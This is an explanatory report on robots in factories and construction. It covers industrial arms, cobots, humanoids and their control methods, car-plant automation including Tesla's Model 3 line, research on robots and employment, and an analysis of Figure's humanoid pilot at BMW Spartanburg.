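# Robots in factories and on building sites: what humanoids and other machines can do so far, and whether they could replace most physical labour

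## Factory work, building work and the robots that do it

Manufacturing and construction both depend on manual labour. Robots have done some factory work since the 1960s, chiefly welding, painting and heavy lifting in car plants, but they remain rare on building sites. In the 2020s companies began to run robots with neural networks, programs that learn from examples and don't need written instructions for every movement. Some companies also gave their robots a human shape so that one design might do many different jobs. Investors have put billions of dollars into the idea that such robots could eventually do most manual work.

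### Workers and their tasks

US manufacturers employed 12.7 million people in November 2026 and construction firms 8.4 million, according to preliminary payroll counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Together that is about 13 per cent of US jobs outside farming. Many of these people are managers, engineers or clerks. The bureau's *Manufacturing* page gives 8.75 million production workers for August 2026, and its *Construction* page gives 6.05 million construction workers for June, so nearly 15 million people do the hands-on work. The payroll survey leaves out self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026), so the true number is higher, especially in construction.

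Manufacturing gained 101,000 jobs and construction gained 95,000 between December 2025 and October 2026, according to seasonally adjusted data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employment depends on demand for goods and buildings as well as on machinery, so these gains do not show whether robots have displaced any workers.

Manufacturing accounted for 13.7 per cent of employment worldwide in 2024, down from 14.3 per cent in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, projects an unemployment rate of 4.9 per cent for 2026, or 186 million people, in *Global job quality stagnates despite resilient growth*. Those figures imply about 3.6 billion people in work, roughly half a billion of them in manufacturing.

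Assembly is by far the largest occupation in US factories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A look at manufacturing occupations for National Manufacturing Day* (2025) lists 1.1 million general assemblers in May 2024, more than a quarter of them in plants that make motor vehicles or vehicle parts. It also lists 377,000 inspectors and sorters, 302,000 operators of packaging and filling machines, and 229,000 assemblers of electrical equipment. These two million people usually repeat a task at a fixed station while the parts come to them. Another 586,000 move materials by hand or by truck, which is repetitive but involves a lot of moving around. The 430,000 machinery mechanics and maintenance workers go to whatever has broken. The 279,000 welders could be counted with either the repetitive jobs or the repair jobs, since one may weld the same bracket all day while another repairs a cracked frame.

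Work at a fixed station can still be hard for a machine. For example, a worker plugging a wiring harness into a car door has to handle a limp bundle of wires that lies differently each time, and can feel when the connector is fully in.

Construction workers travel to the structure they are building, and firms in the sector usually work at several project sites. In 2025 the sector employed 930,000 labourers, 600,000 electricians, 571,000 carpenters and 302,000 equipment operators, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some of the work is repetitive, and a bricklayer makes much the same movement hundreds of times a day, but conditions change as the wall grows, the scaffold rises and the weather turns. An electrician rewiring an old house may not know what is behind the plaster until they cut into it. Electricians, carpenters and plumbers practise skilled trades, which are manual occupations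 that take years to learn. Across all industries, the United States had 757,220 electricians, 670,090 carpenters and 465,840 plumbers and pipefitters in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

Engineers call a workplace structured when a company has arranged it so that parts, positions and lighting hardly vary, as in a car body shop. They call it unstructured when the layout, objects and conditions change and nobody can fix them in advance, as in a half-built house. Many workplaces fall in between, and a company can make one more structured by buying racks, clamps and lamps. The cost of a robot should include any such equipment it needs.

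### Types of robot

An industrial robot is a programmable arm, usually bolted down and fenced off, that repeats set motions. Several million are in service around the world. The common design has six motorised joints, enough to put a tool at any position and angle within reach. It can return to the same point within a fraction of a millimetre thousands of times a day, but it needs surroundings built for it. The parts must be nearly identical, and a fixture must hold each one in the same place. The fence must keep people out because a basic arm will hit anything in its path.

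A collaborative arm, or "cobot", is lighter and slower than a conventional industrial arm, and sensors in its joints stop it when it touches something unexpected. It can work beside people without a fence if the whole task is safe, including the tool. An arm that holds a blade or a hot part may still need a fence. Cobots carry lighter loads and still need parts in roughly known positions.

Mobile robots are wheeled platforms that carry bins, shelves or pallets. Older ones follow wires or magnetic tape in the floor, while newer ones use laser scanners and cameras to locate themselves on a stored map and steer around obstacles. They need level floors and clear aisles, and a person or another machine has to load them unless they have their own arm.

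A humanoid has a torso, two arms and a head, on legs or on wheels. The wheeled version needs the same level floor as any mobile robot, but can reach with two hands at the height of a person's shoulders. The legged version can climb stairs and step over a cable, but its motors must work constantly to keep it upright. If its power is cut, it falls, possibly onto someone, whereas a fixed arm's brakes lock it in place. According to McKinsey's article *Humanoid robots*, the existing international safety rules (ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066) cover arms and collaborative robots, and a standard for humanoids that addresses falls, ISO 25785-1, was still in development. Humanoids in warehouse trials therefore worked in partly separated areas, which removes some of the advantage of a machine meant to share space with people.

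There are also still few humanoids. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped 13,318 in 2025, a figure reprinted in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (Shimel, 2026), a trade-press review of the industry. Developers of construction robots have instead mostly automated existing vehicles, such as excavators, or built machines for a single job, such as laying blocks.

### Methods of control

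The oldest method is programmed motion. A technician stores a series of points, either by guiding the arm to each one with a handheld controller or by setting them in a computer simulation. Software then computes a smooth path between the points and the joint angles that will keep the tool on that path. Many hundreds of times a second, a control loop compares each joint's measured angle with its target and adjusts the motor current to reduce the difference. If a part is two centimetres out of place, the robot still follows the stored path and welds in the wrong place. A camera can measure the offset so that the software can add it to every stored point, but only if someone has foreseen the variation and written the correction.

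In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. The operator moves a pair of small replicas of the robot's arms, or wears a headset and hand trackers, and the robot copies the movements while its cameras send back pictures. Because the person makes all the decisions, the robot can handle objects that no programmer anticipated. The method saves no labour unless one operator can look after several robots, but it can keep the operator out of dangerous places. It also produces a recording of the camera images, the joint angles and the operator's commands at each instant.

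Engineers use those recordings to teach robots by demonstration. They collect hundreds or thousands of examples of a task and train a neural network to output the command that the person gave in each recorded situation. In the simplest form, training minimises the average of ‖π(o) − a‖², where *o* is the sensor data at one instant, *a* is the operator's command and π(o) is the network's output. When the trained robot makes a slightly wrong movement, it ends up in a position that no demonstration contains, where its next output is likely to be worse. In the worst case, the accumulated error grows with the square of the number of steps. Engineers counter this by having a person take over when the robot drifts and adding the correction to the training data. They also train the network to output a short stretch of movement at a time, which leaves fewer points at which errors can build up.

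A vision-language-action model extends the same idea. It is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bracket in the blue bin", into robot movements, in a loop:

1. Cameras on the head and wrists take pictures, and sensors in the joints report their angles.
2. The network divides each picture into small patches and converts the patches, the words of the instruction and the joint angles into lists of numbers.
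3. A large central network combines them. Developers have usually trained it on pictures and text from the internet before training it further on robot recordings.
4. An output stage computes a short sequence of target positions for the arms and hands, often covering about a second.
5. A conventional control loop, much like the one in an industrial robot, turns the targets into motor currents. On a legged machine a balance controller adjusts the legs at the same time.
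6. Before the sequence runs out, the cameras take new pictures and the loop begins again.

Training on pictures and text from the internet lets a robot respond to objects and phrases absent from its own recordings. This is one source of generalisation, which means doing a task with objects or in places that the training data did not include. But pictures and text contain almost nothing about force and touch, so a robot has to learn about these from its own experience or from simulation. McKinsey, a consultancy, judged that robots matched human precision only under controlled conditions and that skills learned in simulation transferred poorly to new tasks. It gave no measurements for either judgement.

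### Measures of performance

Five measures describe how well these machines work. Cycle time is the number of seconds a robot takes to complete one round of a repeated task. Success rate is the share of attempts it completes correctly without human help. An intervention is any time a person must pause, reset or correct the robot. Throughput is the number of correctly finished units per hour, including time lost to stops and failures. Uptime is the share of scheduled working hours in which the robot is fit to run, rather than charging or under repair.

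Robot makers most often publish success rate, and on its own it says little about throughput. Take three imaginary robots that load metal parts into a machine:

| Robot | Cycle time | Success rate | Extra time lost per failure | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 seconds | 98% | 30 seconds | 115 per hour |
| B | 60 seconds | 98% | 10 minutes | 49 per hour |
| C | 30 seconds | 90% | 30 seconds | 98 per hour |

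If *p* is the success rate, *c* the cycle time and *d* the extra time lost per failure, both in seconds, a robot loads 3,600 × *p* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*) parts an hour. Robots A and B have the same success rate, but A loads more than twice as many parts because B is slower and each of its failures stops work until a technician arrives. Robot C's failure rate is five times B's, yet it still loads twice as many parts as B. However, C fails about eleven times an hour and B about once, so B might be the better purchase where a badly loaded part could wreck the machine.

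An assembly line also requires a minimum speed. If a car body arrives every 60 seconds, a robot that takes 75 seconds per cycle cannot do the job, however rarely it fails.

Charging time also reduces output. Most humanoids ran for two to four hours on a charge when McKinsey reviewed them, while shifts last eight to twelve hours. If robot A works for three hours and then charges for one, its average over the shift falls from 115 parts an hour to 86. Battery packs that a worker or the robot itself can swap in minutes would recover most of the loss.

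The source of a figure also matters. Shimel separates figures from independent bodies, customers and robot makers, and warns against treating company-reported success rates as audited results. A maker can raise its success rate by leaving out attempts in which an operator stepped in, or by choosing easy parts. Shimel's test for the industry is whether customers keep paying for useful work done without hidden human help, and a success rate published without a count of interventions cannot show whether robots meet that test.

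### The argument over the human shape

One argument for humanoids is that factories and warehouses already have doors, stairs, benches, carts and tool handles sized for people, and rebuilding an old plant around conventional robots can cost more than the robots themselves. A machine with a person's reach and grip could in principle take over a workstation without modification, then move to another when the product changes. Its maker could sell one design to many industries and spread the development cost. McKinsey found the shape useful at existing sites designed for people and for inspecting hazardous plants where the route includes stairs and catwalks. The shape also helps with training data, because an operator's arm movements carry over easily to a robot with similar arms. Developers hope to use video of people at work in the same way.

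Most factory floors are flat, so wheels can do the job of legs with fewer motors, less energy and much less risk of a fall. A fixed arm draws mains power, lifts heavier parts and holds its position more precisely than a humanoid can. Humanoids are also expensive. McKinsey put the cost of prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 each and estimated that it would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete with human labour across mainstream industries. The median US team assembler earned $46,140 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so even a $150,000 prototype costs more than three years of an assembler's wages, before repairs and supervision.

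Being shaped like a human does not give a robot human abilities. A person's hand has roughly 20 to 27 independent ways of moving, whereas most robot hands have many joints that move together, which limits them to simple grasps.

Much of the disagreement is about how many different jobs one robot can do. A humanoid that only carries bins between two points competes with conveyors and wheeled carts, and seems unlikely to beat them on price. No conventional machine would compete with a robot that could do twenty jobs in the same plant, but that versatility would depend far more on its hands and control software than on its legs. The early trials that McKinsey reviewed consisted mainly of moving components and totes (plastic carrying bins) through mapped areas, which a wheeled machine with an arm can often do as well. The case for legs is stronger on building sites, which have ladders, rubble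 and unfinished stairs, but McKinsey thought humanoids fell especially far short of human dexterity and mobility in such unstructured settings.

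## Fixed industrial robots in car plants

Car makers have used robots for longer than any other industry. In 1961 General Motors put the first industrial robot to work at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. For decades, robots have done most of the welding and painting in large car plants, while people have done most of the final assembly.

### The number of robots

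The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counts industrial robots every year. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), 5 million were in service in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, about 45 times Omdia's estimate of humanoid shipments. They installed 542,076 in 2024, according to the IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

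China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, and Chinese companies made slightly more than half of the robots it installed. Its car industry installed 78,900, up 38 per cent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), but its electronics industry installed more, 96,400. Worldwide, electronics makers bought slightly more robots than car makers in 2024. In the United States, the car industry was still the largest buyer in 2025, with 13,500 of about 38,000 robots, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

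To compare countries of different sizes, the federation uses robot density, which is the number of robots in service divided by the number of manufacturing employees. The figures for 2025 below come from the federation's release and from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish trade-press report on the same data.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
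|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 469 |
| World | over 600,000 | 152 |

The world average is one robot for every 66 employees, and South Korea has one for every nine. Car plants have far more robots per employee. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported from IFR data that Japan's car industry had the fourth-highest density of any country's car industry, with 1,531 robots per 10,000 employees, or more than six employees for each robot.

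Older density figures for China are unreliable. In 2025 the IFR put China's 2024 density at 567, the third highest in the world. In April 2026 it revised the figure to 166, in 22nd place, after China's statistics bureau updated its employment data. Both figures are based on about 2 million robots, so they imply manufacturing workforces of roughly 36 million and 122 million. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, used the same calculation to question the IFR's workforce estimate for China, and found that the IFR's estimate for the United States matched official payroll data. The correction also lowered the 2024 world average from 177 to 132, so the 2025 average of 152 is an increase on the corrected figure.

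### Welding and painting

A car plant has four main stages. The press shop stamps sheet metal into panels, the body shop welds the panels into a shell, and the paint shop coats it. In final assembly, workers and machines add everything else, including the engine or battery, wiring, dashboard, seats, glass and wheels. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*, employees in the press and body shops mainly monitor, control and maintain the machines.

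Welding suits an industrial robot because the panels are stiff and clamps hold each one in the same place. The robot moves a heavy welding gun to a stored point, closes it on the metal and passes a current. The robot maker ABB notes in *Why robots are focusing on final assembly processes* that automated body-shop lines stop and go, so each shell stands still while the arms work on it. Engineers can also measure progress easily by counting the share of spot welds that robots make. People still had to load panels into some of the welding fixtures, a job that the company Figure later gave to its humanoids at a BMW plant.

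In the paint shop the car body is still an empty, rigid shell, and the spray head does not touch it, so small errors in position matter little. The work exposes people to fumes, and every car needs an even coat. In 2018 Harbour, Schmidt and Berking, of the consultancy Oliver Wyman, put automation in paint shops at more than 90 per cent in most mature markets. They argued that car makers had already automated most of what they could, and that further large savings would require new processes and car designs.

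### Why people still do final assembly

Werner Geiger of the consultancy Agamus Consult told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that final assembly in Western Europe is 20 to 35 per cent automated, depending on the plant and the car. An executive at Symbio, which sells robot software, gave Assembly Magazine a figure of only 5 per cent in 2022. Neither estimate came with a definition. Final assembly has no common unit of work like the spot weld, so some of the gap may come from different ways of counting.

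Machines do the heavy or standardised jobs, such as fitting windows, running tests and lowering the body onto the powertrain, a step known as the "marriage". At Volkswagen's plant in Emden, an automated marriage station identifies each vehicle and adjusts its gripping points and movements to match, so several types of chassis and battery can share a line.

Wiring is much harder to automate. A wire harness is a branching bundle of cables, connectors and clips that links the car's electrical parts. *Overview of Computer Vision Techniques in Robotized Wire Harness Assembly* (2023) divides installation in the cabin into four steps, based on observations at a car plant. Machines prepare the packed harness, and lifting equipment moves it into the car. Workers then untangle it and lay it along its route, and finally fix it in place and plug it in. Some harnesses weigh about 40 kilograms, according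 to *A Systematic Literature Review of Computer Vision Applications* (2023), and workers have to reach far into the car and push connectors into place with considerable force. Plants therefore have good reasons to automate the job, both to reduce injuries and to improve quality, but most have not managed to.

Robots struggle with a wire harness because it changes shape whenever something touches it. Nissan and the University of Tennessee worked on a related problem in making harnesses by having a robot repeatedly insert a 1.6-millimetre terminal into a 1.8-millimetre opening, according to *Has the wire harness finally become robot-ready?* in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions. The task became much harder as wires filled the connector and left the robot less room. The article gives no success rate or cycle time.

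Rigid parts cause trouble too, because small errors add up as workers attach one part to another. If five parts sit in a chain and each may be half a millimetre out of place, the last could be off by as much as 2.5 millimetres. If the errors are independent, a typical figure is √5 × 0.5, or about 1.1 millimetres. A person feels a bolt catch and shifts it slightly, but a robot that cannot sense force jams the bolt or strips the thread.

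Much of the work also takes place inside the shell, under the dashboard or behind trim, where an arm big enough to reach the spot may not fit through the door opening. Most assembly lines move slowly and continuously, so a robot has to track the car while it works. Car makers often build petrol, hybrid and electric versions on the same line. Their layouts differ, and a robot needs a separate program for every variation.

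Geiger warned that the failure of one fully automated station can also idle large parts of a line, along with the people on it. Suppose a line has 50 stations with no spare cars waiting between them, and each station works 99 per cent of the time and fails independently. The whole line then runs only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, of the time. At 99.9 per cent per station it runs 95 per cent of the time. According to Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner, many Western plants already have more capacity than they need, so their owners see little to gain from more machines, while Chinese manufacturers and new entrants are automating more aggressively.

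Some engineers are trying to change the product to suit the robot. In a German research project called Next2OEM, companies designed a harness together with the equipment to make and install it, using accessible connectors and predictable cable routes. Ingo Busche of Audi said that large parts of the industry automate no more than about 10 per cent of harness manufacturing and assembly today, while the project's demonstrator reached around 90 per cent. A demonstrator does not have to keep up with a car line for years or handle every version of a model, so 90 per cent is the most that plants can expect soon. BMW has shortened the wiring in its Neue Klasse cars by 600 metres and divided the harness into sections, which makes installation easier for people and may later do the same for robots.

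### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla tried to automate far more of final assembly when it began making the Model 3, its first mass-market car, in 2017. It had simplified the car to make this easier. In its first-quarter letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) said that the general assembly line had fewer than 50 steps, about 70 per cent fewer than a conventional line, and that the wiring harness had half the mass of an average one.

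Tesla aimed for 5,000 cars a week, but by late April 2018 it had made no more than 2,270 in a week. For months the main bottleneck was the line that put battery cells into modules. Tesla got past it by adding semi-automated lines and improving the original ones. On 13 April its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that excessive automation had been a mistake and that humans were underrated (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). By then Tesla had scrapped a complicated network of conveyors meant to carry parts around the factory.

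Tesla said in the shareholder letter that it had cut back automation in portions of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of general assembly, replacing it with semi-automated or manual work. On the accompanying earnings call, Musk gave the example of a machine that used a vision system to pick up fibreglass mats and glue them to the top of the battery pack (Fortune, 2018). The mats were soft, and the machine, which staff called the "flufferbot", was extremely hard to get working. Musk said that human hands were far better at the job. In June he told shareholders that Tesla had tried to automate things that are very easy for a person and very hard for a robot, according to another Fortune report (2018).

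Tesla (2018) reported a larger problem in its second-quarter letter with its main general assembly line, which it had designed around hundreds of robotic lifters that brought components to the cars. The lifters often broke down, and they stood so close together that the line was hard to bring up to speed. Tesla built a second assembly line, with a layout and processes like those it used for its older Model S and Model X. In July 2018 Tesla repeatedly made about 5,000 Model 3s in a week.

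Tesla said the second line roughly matched the main one in quality and production cost, so the lifters had brought no clear saving by then. Tesla also estimated that general assembly, excluding components, made up only about 3 per cent of the cost of a Model 3, so even a perfect robot line could not have made the car much cheaper. Tesla did not report the lifters' downtime or the number of workers on each line in its letters.

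Automation worked elsewhere in the same factory. On Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk said that the body shop was almost entirely automated and could already make over 3,000 cars a week, while general assembly still had to catch up. Stamping, painting and powertrain assembly stayed highly automated. Within general assembly, Tesla reported success with machines that joined the battery and drive unit to the body (the "marriage") and installed the instrument panel, seats and wheels. Geiger's recent list of jobs suited to automation is similar, including the marriage, wheels, seats and windows.

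Tesla said its retreat from full automation was temporary. Pacheco more recently judged that cabin assembly and harness installation remain manual in most cases, even at the world's most advanced car factories.

### Lights-out factories

A "lights-out" factory runs without people on the floor, so it could in principle work in the dark. The journalist Xavier Boucherat recalled in an article on Tesla's troubles that Roger Smith, who ran General Motors in the 1980s, dreamed of one. The best-known working example is outside car making. Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield reported in the magazine *Business 2.0* in 2003 that robots at the Japanese company FANUC were building other robots and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days.

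Such a plant makes a narrow range of products from parts designed for the purpose. After thirty days without supervision, people still come back to deal with worn tools, faults and new products. The body shop is the closest equivalent in a modern car plant. Robots do the production work there for long stretches, and the remaining staff are mostly technicians and people who watch the machines.

No car maker has extended this to the whole factory. BMW's new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, had no old line to work around, yet people do all of its final assembly, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions. Gartner expects at least one car maker to have a fully automated assembly line before 2030. People would still be needed for logistics, repairs and model changes, as they are in the most automated body shops. Pacheco also thinks a company that wants to come close to full automation must design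 its cars for robots to assemble, which takes years because it has to start with a new model.

### Robots and jobs

Economists have studied the effect of industrial robots on employment by comparing places, industries and firms. The best-known study is Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which covers the United States from 1990 to 2007. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and calculated how exposed each one was to robots:

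exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

A zone's exposure to robots from an industry is the share of its jobs in that industry before the robots arrived, multiplied by the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers nationally, adjusted for the industry's growth. For example, a zone with a fifth of its jobs in an industry that added ten robots per thousand workers would have an exposure of two from that industry. American firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in five European countries to isolate the part of U.S. adoption that came from better technology.

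Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. That is about 3.3 jobs lost for each robot, or some 400,000 over the period studied. They assumed that areas with many robot-using industries were not declining for other reasons. Car making used more robots than any other American industry, so the results depend heavily on car-making regions, which also faced foreign competition. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for Chinese imports and several other trends, but they could not rule out every other cause.

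Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner applied a similar method to Germany in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). They found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Workers already in exposed plants tended to stay and move to new tasks, while fewer young people found manufacturing jobs. Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito studied Japan in *Robots and Employment* (2024), using differences in robot prices across industries between 1978 and 2017. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2 per cent, whereas the American study found a fall. Cheaper production seems to have let Japanese firms sell enough extra goods, many of them abroad, to need more staff.

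All three studies measure the effect of fixed robot arms. A machine that could also install a wire harness would affect many more of the jobs in a car plant, so the estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot may not apply to it.

Studies of individual firms usually find that those with robots grow. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, tracks Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and employment by about 10 per cent, while those that did not adopt them lost jobs.

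In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo looked at whether the gains outweighed the losses in France. Of 55,390 manufacturers, 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Hours worked at those firms rose by 10.9 per cent relative to other firms. But where robot-using firms' share of an industry rose by 20 percentage points, total employment in the industry fell by 3.2 per cent, because those firms took sales from competitors that employed more people for the same output.

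## Figure's humanoids at BMW's Spartanburg plant

Loading sheet metal into welding fixtures is one of the jobs still done by hand in car body shops. In 2025 BMW tested legged humanoid robots on this job at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots came from Figure AI, a Californian company founded in 2022 that had raised more than $700 million by April 2025. Both companies published totals for the pilot, such as the number of parts moved, but no measurements of speed or reliability.

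### From first trial to daily shifts

BMW and Figure announced a commercial agreement in January 2024 without disclosing its price or length, according to Del Rey's 2025 Fortune article, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*. By August 2024, a Figure 02, Figure's second model, had spent several weeks at the plant putting sheet metal into fixtures. BMW Group called the trial a success but said that no Figure robots remained there and that it had no definite timetable for bringing them back.

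In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for its customer. A BMW spokesman, Steve Wilson, told Del Rey that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at a time, and that it was practising outside production hours. In March the robot began loading parts during live production. A video that Adcock posted soon afterwards showed one robot working and another standing idle beside it. BMWBLOG, a news site about the carmaker, later reported that two robots shared the job, one working while the other charged, so the "fleet" seems to have been two robots.

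### The loading task

The robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Industrial robots then welded the parts and fed them into the main line. The robot had about 2 seconds to place each part within 5 millimetres of its intended position.

Figure set three targets:

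- **Cycle time:** 84 seconds for the whole cycle, including 37 seconds for loading once the door of the welding fixture had opened.
- **Success rate:** all three parts correctly loaded in more than 99 per cent of cycles in each shift.
- **Interventions:** none per shift.

The remaining 47 seconds of each cycle presumably went on fetching the next parts while the industrial robots welded.

A tolerance of 5 millimetres is loose for an industrial robot, which repeats its position to within a fraction of a millimetre. Meeting it quickly after walking was difficult because a small error in where the feet land also shifts the hands. Figure estimated that its robots took over 1.2 million steps and covered more than 200 miles. Over about 30,000 loads, that is about 40 steps and 11 metres per load, with an average step of only 27 centimetres. The robots were mostly shuffling and turning in a small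 area, and wheels could probably have carried them just as well.

The setting was also highly structured. BMW Group chose the body shop because it was heavily automated and its staff were used to new machines. Automated carts already brought almost all the material to the line. According to BMWBLOG, the robots needed safety barriers, Wi-Fi 6 connections and standard interfaces to the plant's systems. The pilot therefore showed little about whether a humanoid can take over a workstation without changes to its surroundings, or whether it can cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Figure's tests in homes address the second question more directly.

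### Failures per shift

A ten-hour shift has time for about 429 cycles of 84 seconds, so with a 99 per cent success rate the robot would make about 4.3 bad loads per shift. To average one bad load per shift, it would need a success rate of about 99.8 per cent.

Figure's target of no interventions is much harder to meet than its target for success rate. If failures are independent and the success rate is 99 per cent, the chance of a shift without a failure is 0.99⁴²⁹, or about 1.3 per cent. At a success rate of 99.9 per cent, it would be about 65 per cent. At 99 per cent, Figure could meet both targets only if the robot corrected nearly all of its bad loads itself, or if someone fixed them without pausing it.

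Four failures a shift might be tolerable. If each took five minutes to clear, they would stop the robot for about 21 minutes, less than 4 per cent of the shift, and one technician could look after several robots. The failures would cost much more if a badly placed panel was welded into a defective car body, or if a stoppage held up the main line.

Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) noted that Figure did not publish its results against any of the three targets. BMW Group later wrote that the robot positioned parts with millimetre precision and that the pilot had shown "measurable added value", but it gave neither measurements of that value nor the missing results. It also found that movements trained in the laboratory carried over to stable shift work faster than it had expected.

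### Output over the whole pilot

Figure AI reported that its robots loaded over 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of runtime and contributed to over 30,000 X3 sport utility vehicles. BMW gave essentially the same totals. These work out to about three pieces of metal per car, which the robots placed on a fixture in a single load. Spartanburg built 412,799 vehicles in 2025, according to BMWBLOG, so the robots handled parts for roughly 7 per cent of a year's output.

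Those totals imply a much slower average pace than the 84 seconds that the job required:

| | At the required pace | Implied by the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per load | 84 | 150 |
| Loads per hour | 43 | 24 |
| Loads in a ten-hour shift | 429 | 240 |
| Hours for 30,000 loads | 700 | 1,250 |

About 550 hours are left over, possibly because the line often had no work for the robots. Spartanburg built 113,831 X3s in 2021, according to Carmudi's *BMW's plant in Spartanburg, California made 20% more vehicles in 2021*. If the plant worked two ten-hour shifts on 250 days a year, it built about 23 an hour, almost exactly the robots' average. On that estimate, the robots could have kept up with every X3 and spent nearly half their runtime waiting. But the shift pattern is assumed and the output figure is from four years earlier, so the close match may be a coincidence.

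Failures could also explain the gap, but only if the robots fell well short of their targets or took very long to restart. At a cycle time of 84 seconds and a success rate of 99 per cent, each failure would have to stop the robot for an hour and three quarters to bring throughput down to 24 loads an hour. At a success rate of 90 per cent, stops of eight and a half minutes would be enough. People may have loaded the fixture during such stops, which could have kept the line running.

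The hours may not all be production hours either. Figure did not define runtime, so the total could include practice sessions or time when the second robot was switched on but idle. If Figure had counted both robots' hours throughout, the real pace would have been 48 loads an hour, faster than the job required, so double counting probably explains at most part of the gap. A log of stops, with the reason for each, would show which explanation is right. Without one, the idle line is the simplest explanation, but the totals don't prove that the robots could keep up.

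The companies also disagree on the length of the pilot. In BMW's June 2026 press release, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka says ten months and Adcock says eleven. The number of full shifts matters more. Both companies describe ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would total about 2,170 hours over ten months. The reported 1,250 hours would fill only 125 shifts, or 25 weeks. Figure also refers to "six months of daily runtime", so the robots probably worked full shifts for about half a year, after months of practice and shorter sessions.

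A person working at the required pace could have done all 30,000 loads in 700 hours, only about a third of a full-time year. BMW and Figure did not publish how many engineers and technicians supported the robots, so it is unclear whether the pilot saved any labour. Saving none would be normal for a first trial, but this uncertainty means that the pilot does not establish whether the robots were worth their cost.

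### Forearm failures and the new design

The forearm broke down more often than any other part of the robot. It has to fit the motors and wiring for three directions of wrist movement into a narrow space and get rid of the heat the motors produce. In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For its next model, Figure 03, the company removed that board and the cables that flexed as the wrist moved. Each wrist motor's controller now communicates directly with the main computer, which leaves fewer parts to fail.

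Figure AI described hardware failures during the pilot as "minimal" but did not publish the number of failures, the hours between them or the repair times. It also did not publish test results for the new forearm. The redesign shows how useful the pilot was to Figure, since laboratory tests rarely exercise a wrist for ten hours a day over several months.

Figure withdrew the robots from Spartanburg when it began to retire the Figure 02 model in late 2025. BMW regarded the project as a pilot, and its account does not mention a permanent humanoid station in the body shop.

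### Sorting parts with Figure 03

In June 2026 BMW announced a new project at Spartanburg, this time in Hall 52, where workers assemble the X3. The task is sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the cars will need them. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers. A Figure 03, which also walks on legs, picks them out and places them in the slots of a trolley, and an automated vehicle takes the trolley to the assembly workers.

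Sequencing varies more than the loading job did. According to Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, parts may have shifted or rotated in transit, or may partly hide one another. The robot has to grasp thin-walled parts with both hands while moving its feet to keep its reach and balance. It also has to pull a heavy metal cart. A vision-language-action model called Helix 02 controls the whole body. Figure 03 has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its hands, which help when its hands block the view from its head.

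The robot runs for four to five hours on a charge, after which another can take over, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. That is somewhat longer than the two to four hours McKinsey found for most humanoids. A job that lasts a whole shift still needs two robots, which roughly doubles the purchase cost per workstation.

Figure called the work a "first demonstration" of the robot in a logistics workflow and published no cycle time or success rate. Reporters for Automotive Manufacturing Solutions watched a Figure 03 sort parts into a trolley, but their article, *Retooling on the move at BMW Spartanburg*, does not report how long it took or how often it failed. A BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics that the company was still validating the application and gathering experience, and gave no target for the number of robots. Figure's factory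 can build 12,000 robots a year, close to Omdia's estimate of all humanoid shipments in 2025, so the company will need much larger orders than the Spartanburg project to use that capacity.

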